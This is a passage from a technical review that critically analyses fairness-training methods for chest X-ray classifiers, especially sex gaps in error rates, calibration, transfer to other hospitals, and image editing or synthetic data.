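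This is good evidence that the amount of sex information in the features poorly predicts the size of the gap. But it comes from one collection, and the team had removed half of the positive images of women from the data.

The same article casts doubt on how much information about sex DANN removes. In its CheXpert tests, sex remained predictable from DANN's features with an AUROC of about 0.95, even where the gap in error rates was only 0.03. A logistic regression can also miss information that a more flexible predictor finds. After one removal method, linear predictors of sex did little better than chance, while nonlinear ones reached 0.83 to 0.91. Some of the 2024 models with low measured encoding may therefore still contain information about sex that the regression missed.

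Parikh and colleagues also object to removing all information about sex, because a model that detects a disease more common in men necessarily encodes some. For most of these tasks, the disease adds very little information about sex. Given how often men and women in MIMIC-CXR have a pneumothorax, a feature that recorded only that diagnosis would predict sex with an AUROC of 0.506. Differences in disease frequency therefore can't explain AUROCs near 0.98. A model may still need some anatomical information, for example to avoid mistaking breast tissue for consolidation.

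### Narrower gaps at home, at a cost in calibration

In the 2024 article's clearest example on MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which standard models missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN closed this age gap with a similar AUROC. Balanced training reduced gaps in some cases. The article reports similar results for other tasks and attributes, but it shows each method's sex gaps only in plots.

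The plots mark the Pareto front, the smallest gap that any model achieved at each level of AUROC. This probably makes the results look better than they would in practice, because some of the 216 models for each task and attribute will have had small gaps by luck. A team that chose a model from the front and tested it on new patients should expect a somewhat larger gap.

A stable AUROC also doesn't show that the classifier improved for the worse-served group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equal error rates often leads to levelling down, where the gap narrows because performance worsens for the better-served group.

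For No Finding, models with more equal error rates between the sexes also tended to have less equal calibration. The correlation between the sex gap in missed disease and the sex gap in calibration error was R = −0.73. The correlations for age (−0.85), race (−0.64) and sex combined with race (−0.45) were also negative. Fairer models had worse average precision and F1 scores too.

A correlation doesn't show how much matching increases errors in predicted risk, but the edema experiment gives an idea. With the strongest matching, Parikh and colleagues' models overestimated women's risk by 6.9 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3.2. Under standard training, the errors were about zero for women and 1.3 points for men. The artificial shortage of sick women probably made the increase larger than it would be in the original data.

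### When the models moved

Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUROC on the external images. Fairness carried over less predictably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the external images. In another 3, the correlation between the two gaps was positive but below 0.5.

Eight of the 16 combinations involve sex, and four of those involve sex alone. The article names only one of the five reversals in its text, pneumothorax with sex and race combined (R = −0.50, P = 0.0044), and shows the rest in plots. This reversal is weak evidence about women in general because it compares white men with Black women in a single external collection, and CheXpert has only about 270 images of Black women with pneumothorax. A 15% test split, the size the team used, would contain about 40 of those images.

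Merging the external collections is also a problem because a gap between men and women in the merged set may partly reflect differences between hospitals. Pneumothorax is labeled in 0.3% of PadChest images and 28.4% of SIIM-ACR images, and the share of women also varies. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from different hospitals, 28 of their 117 models had a significant sex gap in AUROC. Within individual hospitals, they found such gaps only on PadChest.

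The 2024 article does give one detailed example for sex. A standard No Finding model trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap there, but on MIMIC-CXR it missed disease more often in women. If $E$ is the rate of missed disease, the external gap is the home gap plus the change for men minus the change for women:

$$G_{\text{ext}}=G_{\text{home}}+(E_m^{\text{ext}}-E_m^{\text{home}})-(E_f^{\text{ext}}-E_f^{\text{home}})$$

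The rate rose by 0.008 for men and 0.039 for women, widening the gap from about −0.001 to −0.032. The formula shows which group the move harmed more, but it doesn't explain why.

The gap may come from the test data, as in Weng and colleagues' cross-tests for pneumothorax, rather than from moving the model to another hospital. Glocker and colleagues found a similar gap on MIMIC-CXR whichever of the two collections they trained a model on.

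Differences in disease frequency are one possible reason why fairness changes between hospitals. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2024 study, lists the frequencies by sex. The odds of pneumothorax are 1.45 times as high for men as for women in MIMIC-CXR, but only 1.09 times as high in CheXpert. A model that had learned the MIMIC-CXR ratio would overstate men's odds relative to women's by about a third in CheXpert. Pleural effusion is more common in men in MIMIC-CXR but very slightly more common in women in CheXpert.

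### Choosing a model before the move

A developer often has no images from the hospital that will use the model. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing a model from its results on the developer's own data. They considered only models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best standard model's. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's gap on external data exceeded that of the fairest model they could have chosen with access to that data.

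Choosing the model that encoded patient attributes least, whether encoding was measured by accuracy or AUROC, led to smaller gaps at other hospitals on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the models with the smallest training-hospital gap for each training method, the DANN model had the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

The average covers 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute. Judging by the labels available in each collection, 17 must concern sex alone, 17 age, and 8 race or sex combined with race. The text gives no separate result for sex, so the rule could work mainly for age, where the gaps are much larger.

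The published P-values greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Comparing the accuracy-based rule with the smallest-gap rule gave $P = 9.6\times10^{-94}$. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 values can't produce a P-value below $5\times10^{-25}$, even if the sets don't overlap. The test apparently treated the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. The 42 settings also share models and patients, which further weakens the evidence for the rule.

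There is a theoretical reason why removing information about sex might help only after a move. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, divide the content of an image into features caused by the disease, $X_Z$, and features caused by the patient's sex, $X_A$. Sex features are irrelevant to the label $Y$ if

$$P(Y\mid X_Z,X_A)=P(Y\mid X_Z)$$

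If this holds in the training data, an ideal model doesn't use the sex features, so there is nothing to remove. If it doesn't hold, the sex features help predict the label, and removing them makes predictions worse for patients from the same source. But if the link between sex and the label disappears at another hospital, a model that never learned it may predict better there.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that keeps only relevant information. Real networks encode far more information about sex than the diagnosis requires, so Jones and colleagues also ran experiments on eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, using chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When the training and test images came from the same source, adversarial training left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for both groups.

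They then added bias to one group's training data and tested on unaltered images. Adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group when the bias came from corrupted images and the group was easy to recognise, as the sexes are in chest X-rays. It helped little when cases were missing or labels were wrong. A hospital would therefore need to know what kind of bias its training data contain before expecting a gain.

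### Why the nine-method comparison looked worse

Zhang and colleagues found in 2022 that no method significantly beat balanced training and that forcing equal error rates made the classifier worse for every group. Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both studies, which differ in what they measured and how they chose models.

| | Nine-method comparison, 2022 | Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
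| Main question | Does the worst-served group do better? | Does the gap in missed disease shrink at a similar AUROC? |
| Models compared | The setting with the best AUROC for the worst-served group | All trained models, and the Pareto front |
| Strength of the penalty | Raised until error rates were equal | Varied across twelve random settings |
| Tasks | No Finding, pneumothorax, fracture | No Finding, pneumothorax, effusion, cardiomegaly |
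| Detailed example | Ethnicity, No Finding | Age, cardiomegaly |

Choosing models by AUROC tends to discard those with a slightly lower AUROC but a much smaller gap, while the Pareto front shows them. In the edema experiment, moderate matching cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 with almost no loss of AUROC, but calibration in the same model became less equal.

The choice of measure matters especially for sex gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant sex gap in the false-positive rate in 46 of 54 models on PadChest and 36 of 90 on VinDr-CXR, but few or none of the same models had a significant gap in AUROC. Fairness methods therefore have little sex gap to close when a benchmark uses AUROC, but they can produce a large improvement by shifting the scores when it counts errors at a shared threshold.

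## Pneumonia detection before and after fairness training

Many studies of fairness training show sex gaps only in plots or don't report which sex had worse results. In July 2026, Haupt and colleagues published separate results for men and women, with confidence intervals, for a pneumonia classifier before and after fairness training. Women had more false alarms than men before the training. That gap shrank by two thirds afterward, mostly because men got more false alarms. The gap in pneumonia detection, which already favored men, grew. But the test set was too small to establish that retraining changed either gap.

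### Two versions of one classifier

Haupt and colleagues used the 26,684 images in the public RSNA pneumonia set and split them by patient. Before any training, they set aside 1,000 test images, with 250 showing pneumonia and 250 without it from each sex.

*Validation of expert system enhanced deep learning algorithm for automated screening* reports that, of the images without pneumonia in this set, 8,851 are normal and 11,821 show some other abnormality. These other abnormalities are hard to tell apart from pneumonia, so false alarms are common. But they are unlikely to explain why women had more false alarms, because they are about equally common in both sexes. Counts by sex in *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs*, which used a slightly larger version of the set, imply that they make up 57% of men's negative images and 56% of women's.

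The baseline was an InceptionV3 network pretrained on photographs. The team trained new final layers first, then fine-tuned the upper part of the network. They did this from five random starting points and averaged the five probabilities for each patient. They chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J on validation images and applied it to both sexes.

The retrained version had the same architecture, schedule and starting points, with two changes:

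- **Balanced batches.** Every batch contained equal numbers of men with pneumonia, men without it, women with it and women without it.
- **Adversarial debiasing.** A small second network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, tried to predict sex from the features of the last convolutional block, and a reversed gradient removed the clues it used. The strength of the reversal rose from 0 to 0.45 over the first ten passes through the training data during fine-tuning, then stayed there.

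The adversary didn't receive the diagnosis, which can be a problem when a disease is more common in one sex. Balanced batches avoid this because diagnosis and sex are unrelated in them. The article doesn't report how much information about sex remained in the features, and a similar method removed little of it in Parikh and colleagues' tests.

### The gaps before and after

Overall AUROC was 0.859 before retraining and 0.864 after. The table gives the results by sex, with 95% intervals for the gaps. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative Brier gap favors men.

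| Measure | Men, before → after | Women, before → after | Sex gap before | Sex gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 → 0.878 | 0.837 → 0.851 | +0.045 (+0.002 to +0.091) | +0.026 (−0.018 to +0.069) |
| Specificity | 0.780 → 0.748 | 0.707 → 0.723 | +0.073 (+0.006 to +0.145) | +0.025 (−0.054 to +0.099) |
| Sensitivity | 0.820 → 0.860 | 0.800 → 0.804 | +0.020 (−0.049 to +0.090) | +0.056 (−0.006 to +0.122) |
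| Brier score | 0.140 → 0.142 | 0.170 → 0.163 | −0.030 (−0.060 to −0.003) | −0.021 (−0.050 to +0.007) |

Men did better on every measure before and after fairness training, with fewer false alarms and more detected disease. It is unusual for one sex to have both advantages at a shared threshold. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, the sex with fewer false alarms also had lower sensitivity in 102 of 117 models on MIMIC-CXR and 87 of 117 on CheXpert, as happens when one sex simply has higher scores. A separate threshold for women could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

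The baseline gap may be partly due to chance. The interval for the AUROC gap only just excludes zero, and Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex gap in AUROC or false-positive rate on the NIH images, from which the RSNA set was drawn.

### Who got the extra false alarms

The counts make the changes easier to follow:

| Out of 250 patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with pneumonia, detected | 205 | 215 | +10 |
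| Women with pneumonia, detected | 200 | 201 | +1 |
| Men without pneumonia, false alarm | 55 | 63 | +8 |
| Women without pneumonia, false alarm | 73 | 69 | −4 |

Women had 18 more false alarms than men before retraining and 6 more afterwards. The gap narrowed mostly because men had 8 more false alarms than before, while women had only 4 fewer. In contrast, about three quarters of the reduction in the AUROC gap came from better ranking among women, and the rest came from slightly worse ranking among men.

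The classifier also detected pneumonia in 10 more men, so this isn't purely levelling down. Men's AUROC barely changed, while their detected cases and false alarms both rose, as they would if the threshold were lowered on an unchanged model.

The threshold fell from 0.462 to 0.425, but the two values aren't directly comparable because retraining can shift or stretch the whole range of scores. The number of positive results is a better comparison. Together, retraining and the new threshold raised that number from 260 to 278 among the 500 men and left it nearly unchanged among the 500 women, at 273 before and 270 after.

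Haupt and colleagues report each version's error rates only at its own threshold. Comparing the versions at the same overall false-positive rate would show how much of the change came from the retraining rather than the threshold.

### Did retraining change the gap?

The interval for the AUROC gap excluded zero before retraining and included it afterwards, but this doesn't show that retraining removed the gap. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, and each contains the other's estimate. A gap of +0.03, for instance, is compatible with both sets of results.

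The change in the gap is the result that matters, and it needs its own interval. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* makes the same point about drug trials, where testing an effect for significance within each subgroup doesn't show whether the effect differs between subgroups. Haupt and colleagues report the changes in the gaps without intervals.

Overlapping intervals also don't prove that the gap stayed the same. Both versions classified the same 1,000 images. If the women in the test set happened to be hard cases, both measured gaps would be too large, and much of that error would cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. The article gives intervals for the changes in *overall* performance that account for this pairing, and they allow a rough estimate.

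Let $D_m$ and $D_f$ be the changes for men and women, and suppose that they vary independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{SD}\left(\frac{D_m+D_f}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2},\qquad \text{SD}(D_m-D_f)=\sqrt2\,\sigma$$

The overall change is approximately the average on the left, and the change in the gap is the difference on the right. Its margin of error is therefore about twice as wide as that of the overall change:

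| Measure | Change in the sex gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | −0.019 | −0.039 to +0.001 |
| Specificity | −0.048 | −0.099 to +0.003 |
| Sensitivity | +0.036 | −0.015 to +0.087 |

The data suggest smaller gaps in AUROC and specificity, but all three intervals include zero. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat the thresholds as fixed and leave out the variation that another five training runs would introduce. The AuntMinnieEurope headline *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* overstates these results. Among 500 women, the improvement was one more detected case and four fewer false alarms.

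### Balancing and adversarial debiasing on their own

Haupt and colleagues also tested each change separately:

| Training | Sex gap in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.045 | +0.002 to +0.091 |
| Balanced batches only | +0.027 | −0.018 to +0.073 |
| Adversarial debiasing only | +0.003 | −0.044 to +0.049 |
| Both | +0.026 | −0.018 to +0.069 |

They conclude that adversarial debiasing was the main reason for the smaller gap, but the last row is hard to reconcile with this. If adversarial debiasing could nearly close the gap on its own, adding it to balanced batches should have helped, yet the combination did no better than balancing alone. More likely, the test set can't rank these methods, since each of the four intervals contains the other three estimates.

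Adversarial debiasing alone achieved a near-zero gap, but its overall AUROC was lower than that of the combination, which had the highest. It is unclear from the article's text whether men's AUROC fell, women's rose, or both.

Haupt and colleagues also suggest that the training data, which were 57% male, contributed to the baseline gap, but the experiments on training mix suggest that an imbalance of this size adds at most about 0.01 to the gap. Balancing the batches probably also raised the share of pneumonia images, since about 21% of the images available for training showed pneumonia, compared with half of every balanced batch. Unless the baseline was also balanced by diagnosis, either change could have narrowed the gap.

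### Heat maps of the lungs

The study also asked whether the network used the lungs less when it classified women. It used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image pushed the network towards its prediction. The last convolutional block produces many grids of numbers, one for each pattern it responds to. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response to pattern $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $n$ is the number of positions and $z$ is the output for the predicted class, then the map is

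$$\alpha_k=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is large when increasing pattern $k$ would strengthen the prediction. In InceptionV3 the grid has only 8 by 8 cells, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of the image and smoothed it. They outlined the lungs with two segmentation programs, had a physician check the outlines, and calculated how much of the total activation fell inside the lungs.

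| Baseline predictions | Inside the lungs, men | Inside the lungs, women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | +3.9 (+1.6 to +6.4) |
| Detected pneumonia | 61.8% | 58.3% | +3.5 (−1.2 to +8.2) |
| Missed pneumonia | 62.8% | 60.6% | +2.2 (−2.7 to +7.1) |
| Correctly negative | 71.5% | 68.1% | +3.3 (+0.7 to +6.1) |
| False alarm | 48.9% | 42.0% | +6.9 (−1.6 to +15.3) |

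The overall difference is unlikely to be sampling noise. Haupt and colleagues treat it as a reason for further research and say it isn't evidence of a cause.

The measure doesn't account for how much of the image the lungs fill. If they fill a smaller part of women's images, even a map with randomly scattered activation would have less of it inside the lungs. Part of the overall difference also comes from women having more false alarms, which have low percentages in both sexes. If women had the same mix of outcomes as men, the difference would be almost one point smaller.

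The measure is also badly suited to testing the role of breast tissue, which Weng and colleagues had examined by cropping. The breasts overlap the lower lungs in a frontal X-ray, so if the network mistook a breast shadow there for pneumonia, the activation would count as inside the lungs.

Grad-CAM is also imprecise. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods on RSNA images, also with InceptionV3. They averaged the boxes that radiologists had drawn around pneumonia in other patients and used that one map for everyone. This average map located pneumonia better than Grad-CAM did, although it contained no information about the patient being examined. Grad-CAM did pass another of their tests, because its maps changed substantially when the researchers replaced the network's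 trained weights with random ones. The maps therefore reflect something the network has learned.

Some possible causes wouldn't appear in such maps. About 77% of the images with pneumonia-like opacities in the RSNA set were taken from front to back, which is common for patients too ill to stand, compared with 18% of the normal images. A network could use the general look of these X-rays as a shortcut. The test set was balanced by sex and diagnosis but not by X-ray direction, so the gap could partly reflect a difference in how often men and women were X-rayed from front to back. Haupt and colleagues list this among the factors they couldn't rule out.

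The percentages are reported only for the baseline classifier. Repeating the measurement on the retrained classifier would show whether the maps changed along with the errors.

### Missed pneumonia or false alarms

Half of the test patients had pneumonia, far more than in most hospital queues. Suppose that a hospital examines 1,000 men and 1,000 women, that 10% of each have pneumonia, and that the error rates stay the same:

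| Per 1,000 patients | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detected | 82 | 86 | 80 | 80 |
| Pneumonia missed | 18 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 198 | 227 | 263 | 248 |
| Positive results that are correct | 29% | 27% | 23% | 24% |

Women would have 65 more false alarms than men before retraining and 22 more afterwards. They would also have 2 more missed cases than men before retraining and about 6 more afterwards. A hospital with a larger share of normal X-rays than the RSNA set would probably have fewer false alarms for both sexes.

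Whether this is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. In triage, a patient whose pneumonia is missed may wait at the back of the queue, while a false alarm mainly makes other patients wait longer. In decision support, a false alarm can lead to further imaging, antibiotics or an unnecessary admission. Haupt and colleagues therefore argue that developers should choose the clinical goal first and judge fairness training against it.

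Net benefit is a way to put numbers on that choice. It subtracts the false positives, multiplied by a weight, from the true positives. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose comparing it between patient groups. They add a term for how common the disease is in each group, which cancels out here because both sexes have the same prevalence. If one missed case is as bad as $k$ false alarms, the net benefit per 1,000 patients, counted in detected cases, is

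$$\text{NB}=\text{detected cases}-\frac{\text{false alarms}}{k}$$

| One missed case is as bad as | Men, before → after | Women, before → after | Sex gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 false alarms | 16.0 → 10.4 | −7.6 → −2.4 | +23.6 → +12.8 |
| 9 false alarms | 60.0 → 60.8 | 50.8 → 52.8 | +9.2 → +8.0 |
| 20 false alarms | 72.1 → 74.7 | 66.9 → 68.0 | +5.2 → +6.7 |

Retraining leaves women slightly better off however heavily a missed case is weighted against a false alarm, because they had fewer false alarms and no fewer detected cases. Men benefit only if a missed case counts as much as more than about 7 false alarms. The sex gap shrinks if a missed case counts as much as fewer than 12 false alarms and grows if it counts as much as more than 12. So by this measure, the same retraining could make a decision-support tool more equal and a triage tool less equal. Both figures are rough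 because they depend on the same few changed predictions as the gaps.

The row for 9 false alarms uses the weighting that the study's own threshold rule implies at this prevalence. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that choosing a threshold by Youden's J treats one missed case as equal to $(1-P)/P$ false alarms, where $P$ is the share of patients who are sick. That is 1 false alarm in the balanced test set and 9 at a prevalence of 10%. A hospital that used the classifier at this threshold would accept that weighting, whether or not its doctors agreed with it.

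If doctors considered a missed case only three times as bad as a false alarm, using the classifier at either threshold would be worse for women than treating every patient as negative. Raising the threshold would be a more obvious remedy than fairness training, but it would also lead to more missed cases.

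## Editing images, adding synthetic ones or replacing the last layer

Besides using balanced batches and adversarial debiasing, several teams have tried to make classifiers fairer by replacing the final layer, altering the training images or separating the features of disease from those of sex, age and ethnicity. Most report smaller gaps between patient groups, but there is little evidence about the sex gap. Only three of the studies give the sex gap in AUROC before and after the change. The gap changed by 0.005 or less in two of them, and the third reports conflicting figures. The two studies that separated features report results only for race or for combined groups.

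### A new final layer

The approach that needs the least computation keeps the network and replaces only its last layer. Mottez, Fay and colleagues tested this in *From Detection to Mitigation*. They ran each image through a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert and recorded its 1,024 features. They then compressed the features with principal component analysis and trained boosted decision trees on them to predict cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and pleural effusion.

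A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. In its simplest form,

$$F_t(h)=F_{t-1}(h)+\eta f_t(h),\qquad f_t(h_i)\approx y_i-p_i$$

where $F_t$ is the log-odds of disease after $t$ trees, $f_t$ is the newest tree and $p_i$ is the probability that the earlier trees gave patient $i$. A sick patient with a probability of 0.3 leaves an error of 0.7, and one with 0.9 leaves an error of 0.1, so the next tree mostly corrects the first. The team used 150 trees and a step size $\eta$ of 0.05.

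A tree can also split patients on a feature that reveals their sex and then apply a different rule to each group, which a linear layer cannot do. This might matter because two of the five most influential features for cardiomegaly pushed the original network's predictions in opposite directions for men and women. The team did not test whether the trees used sex in this way.

Mottez and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick, and AUPRC averages it over all levels of sensitivity. Before the change, the absolute gap averaged 1.6 percentage points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common a disease is, because random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the disease's frequency. Cardiomegaly appeared in 12.9% of men's images and 11.2% of women's, while the other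 three diseases were about equally common in both. Random guessing would therefore produce an average sex gap of about 0.5 points.

With the trees, the sex gap shrank and overall AUPRC stayed the same or rose, on CheXpert and in an external test on MIMIC-CXR. The article plots the new gaps but doesn't list their values. The trees did as well as or better than adversarial training, reweighting, augmentation of badly served groups and active learning. Those four methods retrain about 8 million weights, while the new layer has about 20,000 parameters. Active learning starts with 15,000 labeled images and adds the 2,000 that the model is least certain about in each of ten rounds. Combining active learning with the trees reduced the gaps most, averaged over five runs.

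The team chose its settings by subtracting the gaps for sex, age and race from overall AUPRC. Race had by far the largest gap, so a setting could score well without narrowing the sex gap much. The article's one numerical before-and-after example compares women of different races, so it can't show whether the gap between women and men changed. The share of pleural effusions missed fell from 15.9% to 14.9% in white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% in Black women, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% in Asian women.

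The improvement may come more from refitting the last layer than from using trees. Mottez's student report on the same method, *Lightweight Model Adaptation for Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning Models*, found trees slightly but not significantly better than logistic regression, which replaces the last layer with another linear one. The result also depended on the network that supplied the features. With features from the foundation model MedImageInsight, the sex gap rose on CheXpert and fell on MIMIC-CXR.

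### Editing sex out of the image

Another approach removes the visible signs of sex from the images before the disease classifier trains on them. Hu and colleagues introduced one such method in 2024. In January 2026, Solomon, Alsahag and Ziabari tested a new version on the NIH images in *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*.

The editing network has an encoder, which compresses the X-ray into features, and a decoder, which rebuilds it with a different value for sex. The network's training minimises

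$$L=100\,L_{\text{rec}}+10\,L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term penalises changes to the image. The second is low when a classifier recognises the target sex, and the third is low when a second network cannot distinguish the result from a real X-ray. An edit strength of 0 sets the target to the patient's recorded sex, 1 sets it to the opposite sex, and 0.5 sets it to an image that shows neither. A second version of the editor does the same for age.

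Hu's encoder was a U-Net, a convolutional network with direct connections that carry fine detail from encoder to decoder. Solomon and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer and removed those connections. The transformer divides the image into 256 patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. This could help it change signs of sex that are spread across the image, such as breast tissue and rib shape.

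A separate network recognised sex with an AUROC of 0.997 in the original images and 0.83 after the transformer's neutral edit. At full strength the AUROC was 0.016, which means the network was almost always wrong because the edited images showed clear signs of the opposite sex. The halfway point is unstable. In one example, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.5 cut the predicted probability that the patient was male from 0.996 to 0.196. The neutral set may therefore contain many images that clearly look male or female.

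The team then trained disease classifiers on the edited images and compared these classifiers with four alternatives. Mixup trains on blends of two images, and manifold mixup trains on blends of their features. The table gives medians over 15 labels.

| Training | AUROC, worse-served sex | Absolute sex gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.749 | 0.030 |
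| Images edited by the transformer | 0.746 | 0.026 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.711 | 0.031 |
| Mixup | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Images edited by the U-Net | 0.486 | 0.022 |

The transformer's edits narrowed the gap by 0.005 but lowered performance for the worse-served sex by 0.014. Overall AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.776. This is levelling down, since the classifier became less accurate for both sexes.

Solomon and colleagues tested the six strategies with a Friedman test, which compares average ranks. The strategies differed significantly in the AUROC of the worst subgroup ($p=5.2\times10^{-27}$), where the U-Net ranked last, but not in the spread of AUROC across subgroups (p = 0.32).

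The U-Net's failure is probably weak evidence about Hu's method. The retrained U-Net hardly changed the images, and the separate network could still classify sex from them with an AUROC of 0.996. A classifier trained on almost unchanged images should score close to 0.80 overall, but this one scored 0.49. A fault in the pipeline is a more likely explanation than the removal of sex information. The team reports that a major script for generating the edited images was missing and that it had to write a replacement. Hu and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.776 for the worse-served sex and a gap of only 0.006 on the same collection.

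### Distorting the images

A simpler way to hide signs of sex is to distort every image at random. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated MIMIC-CXR images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. They then trained a DenseNet-121 to detect ten findings and tested it on 58,618 undistorted images.

The absolute sex gap in the error rate fell from 0.027 to 0.021, a 22% reduction according to the abstract. But the gap in AUROC rose from 0.010 to 0.014, and average AUROC over the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724. The distortions barely hid sex, since a network trained to recognise it reached an AUROC of 0.992 on the original images and 0.986 on the distorted ones.

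The published intervals are hard to interpret. For the gap in the error rate, the interval is −0.009 to 0.063 before and −0.014 to 0.055 after, although an absolute gap cannot be negative. The intervals may partly reflect differences between the ten findings, and they are far wider than the change of 0.006.

### Training on generated X-rays

If a hospital has too few images of some patients, a generator can produce more. The usual generator is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real image $x_0$:

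$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the image gradually disappears. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and a description $c$, such as a diagnosis, by minimising

$$\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right\|^2$$

To make a new X-ray, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. If the description includes sex, a team can generate as many images of women with pneumothorax as it wants.

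In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 201,055 CheXpert images. One diffusion model produced images of 64 by 64 pixels and a second enlarged them to 224 by 224. They then trained a classifier for five diseases and found that using only generated images gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

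On an external test set of 17,723 NIH images, the average AUROC was 5.2% higher than with standard training and the sex gap was 44.6% smaller, both in relative terms. The article plots the absolute gaps, averaged over five random starting points, but doesn't list their values or identify in its text which sex had worse results.

Better balance between the sexes cannot explain this result. The team could give the X-ray generator only a diagnosis, so they could not request more images of women, and 59% of the generator's training images were of men. Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images act as regularisation, which keeps a classifier from fitting peculiarities of its training data. Much of the gain may also have come from one disease, cardiomegaly, for which AUROC rose by 21.1%. If that figure comes from the NIH test, it accounts for roughly four fifths of the average improvement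 over five diseases.

In April 2026, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, reported a larger reduction. They turned CheXpert labels into captions such as "Chest X-ray of a patient showing pneumonia" and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion, a general image generator. To save computation, they kept each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trained a small correction to it:

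$$W'=W+BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are so narrow that the team trained 2.4 million weights instead of 860 million. The team then generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each label, and gave demographic information for about a tenth of them.

The article's results for sex are inconsistent. According to the text, raising the share of generated images from 0 to 100% cut the sex gap of a ResNet-50 classifier from 0.030 to 0.003, while AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. But in the table of results by sex, that classifier has an AUROC of 0.903 for men and 0.892 for women, a gap of +0.011. A second classifier, Swin-T, has a gap of +0.012.

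The same table compares these two classifiers with five different models trained on real images, whose gaps range from +0.011 to +0.031. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training images from that of the model, and one of the five already had a gap as small as the ResNet's. Rehman and colleagues say that they tested on real images, but the ResNet's average AUROC in the table is 0.898, which is close to its 0.902 on generated test images and well above its 0.841 on CheXpert and 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR. It is therefore unclear which images the table describes. They give no intervals for the sex gaps.

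Newer generators offer more control. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) introduced RoentGen-v2, which accepts the patient's sex, age and race as well as the findings. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared it with another generator, CompDiff, by training classifiers on generated images alone. Over four runs, classifiers trained on CompDiff images had a mean AUROC of 0.796 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.736 on CheXpert, compared with 0.785 and 0.728 for RoentGen-v2. In a separate comparison with two other generators, classifiers trained on CompDiff images had lower underdiagnosis rates when evaluated by sex, but the article shows those rates only in a plot.

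A generated image may not show the sex that was requested. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated chest CT slices and checked them with a separate sex classifier, whose output matched the requested sex in only 84 to 85% of them. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors, but a set generated from equal numbers of requests for each sex may be less balanced than it looks.

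### Separating disease from demographic features

Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about disease apart from information about the patient's group inside the network. Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *Stride-Net*, start by dividing the image into patches and computing features for each. A language model trained on biomedical text turns the name of the label into features of the same kind. A learned mask keeps the patches that best match the label, and an adversary penalises them for revealing the patient's group. The full loss is

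$$L=L_c+\alpha L_{\text{GOT}}+\beta L_s-\gamma L_{\text{conf}}$$

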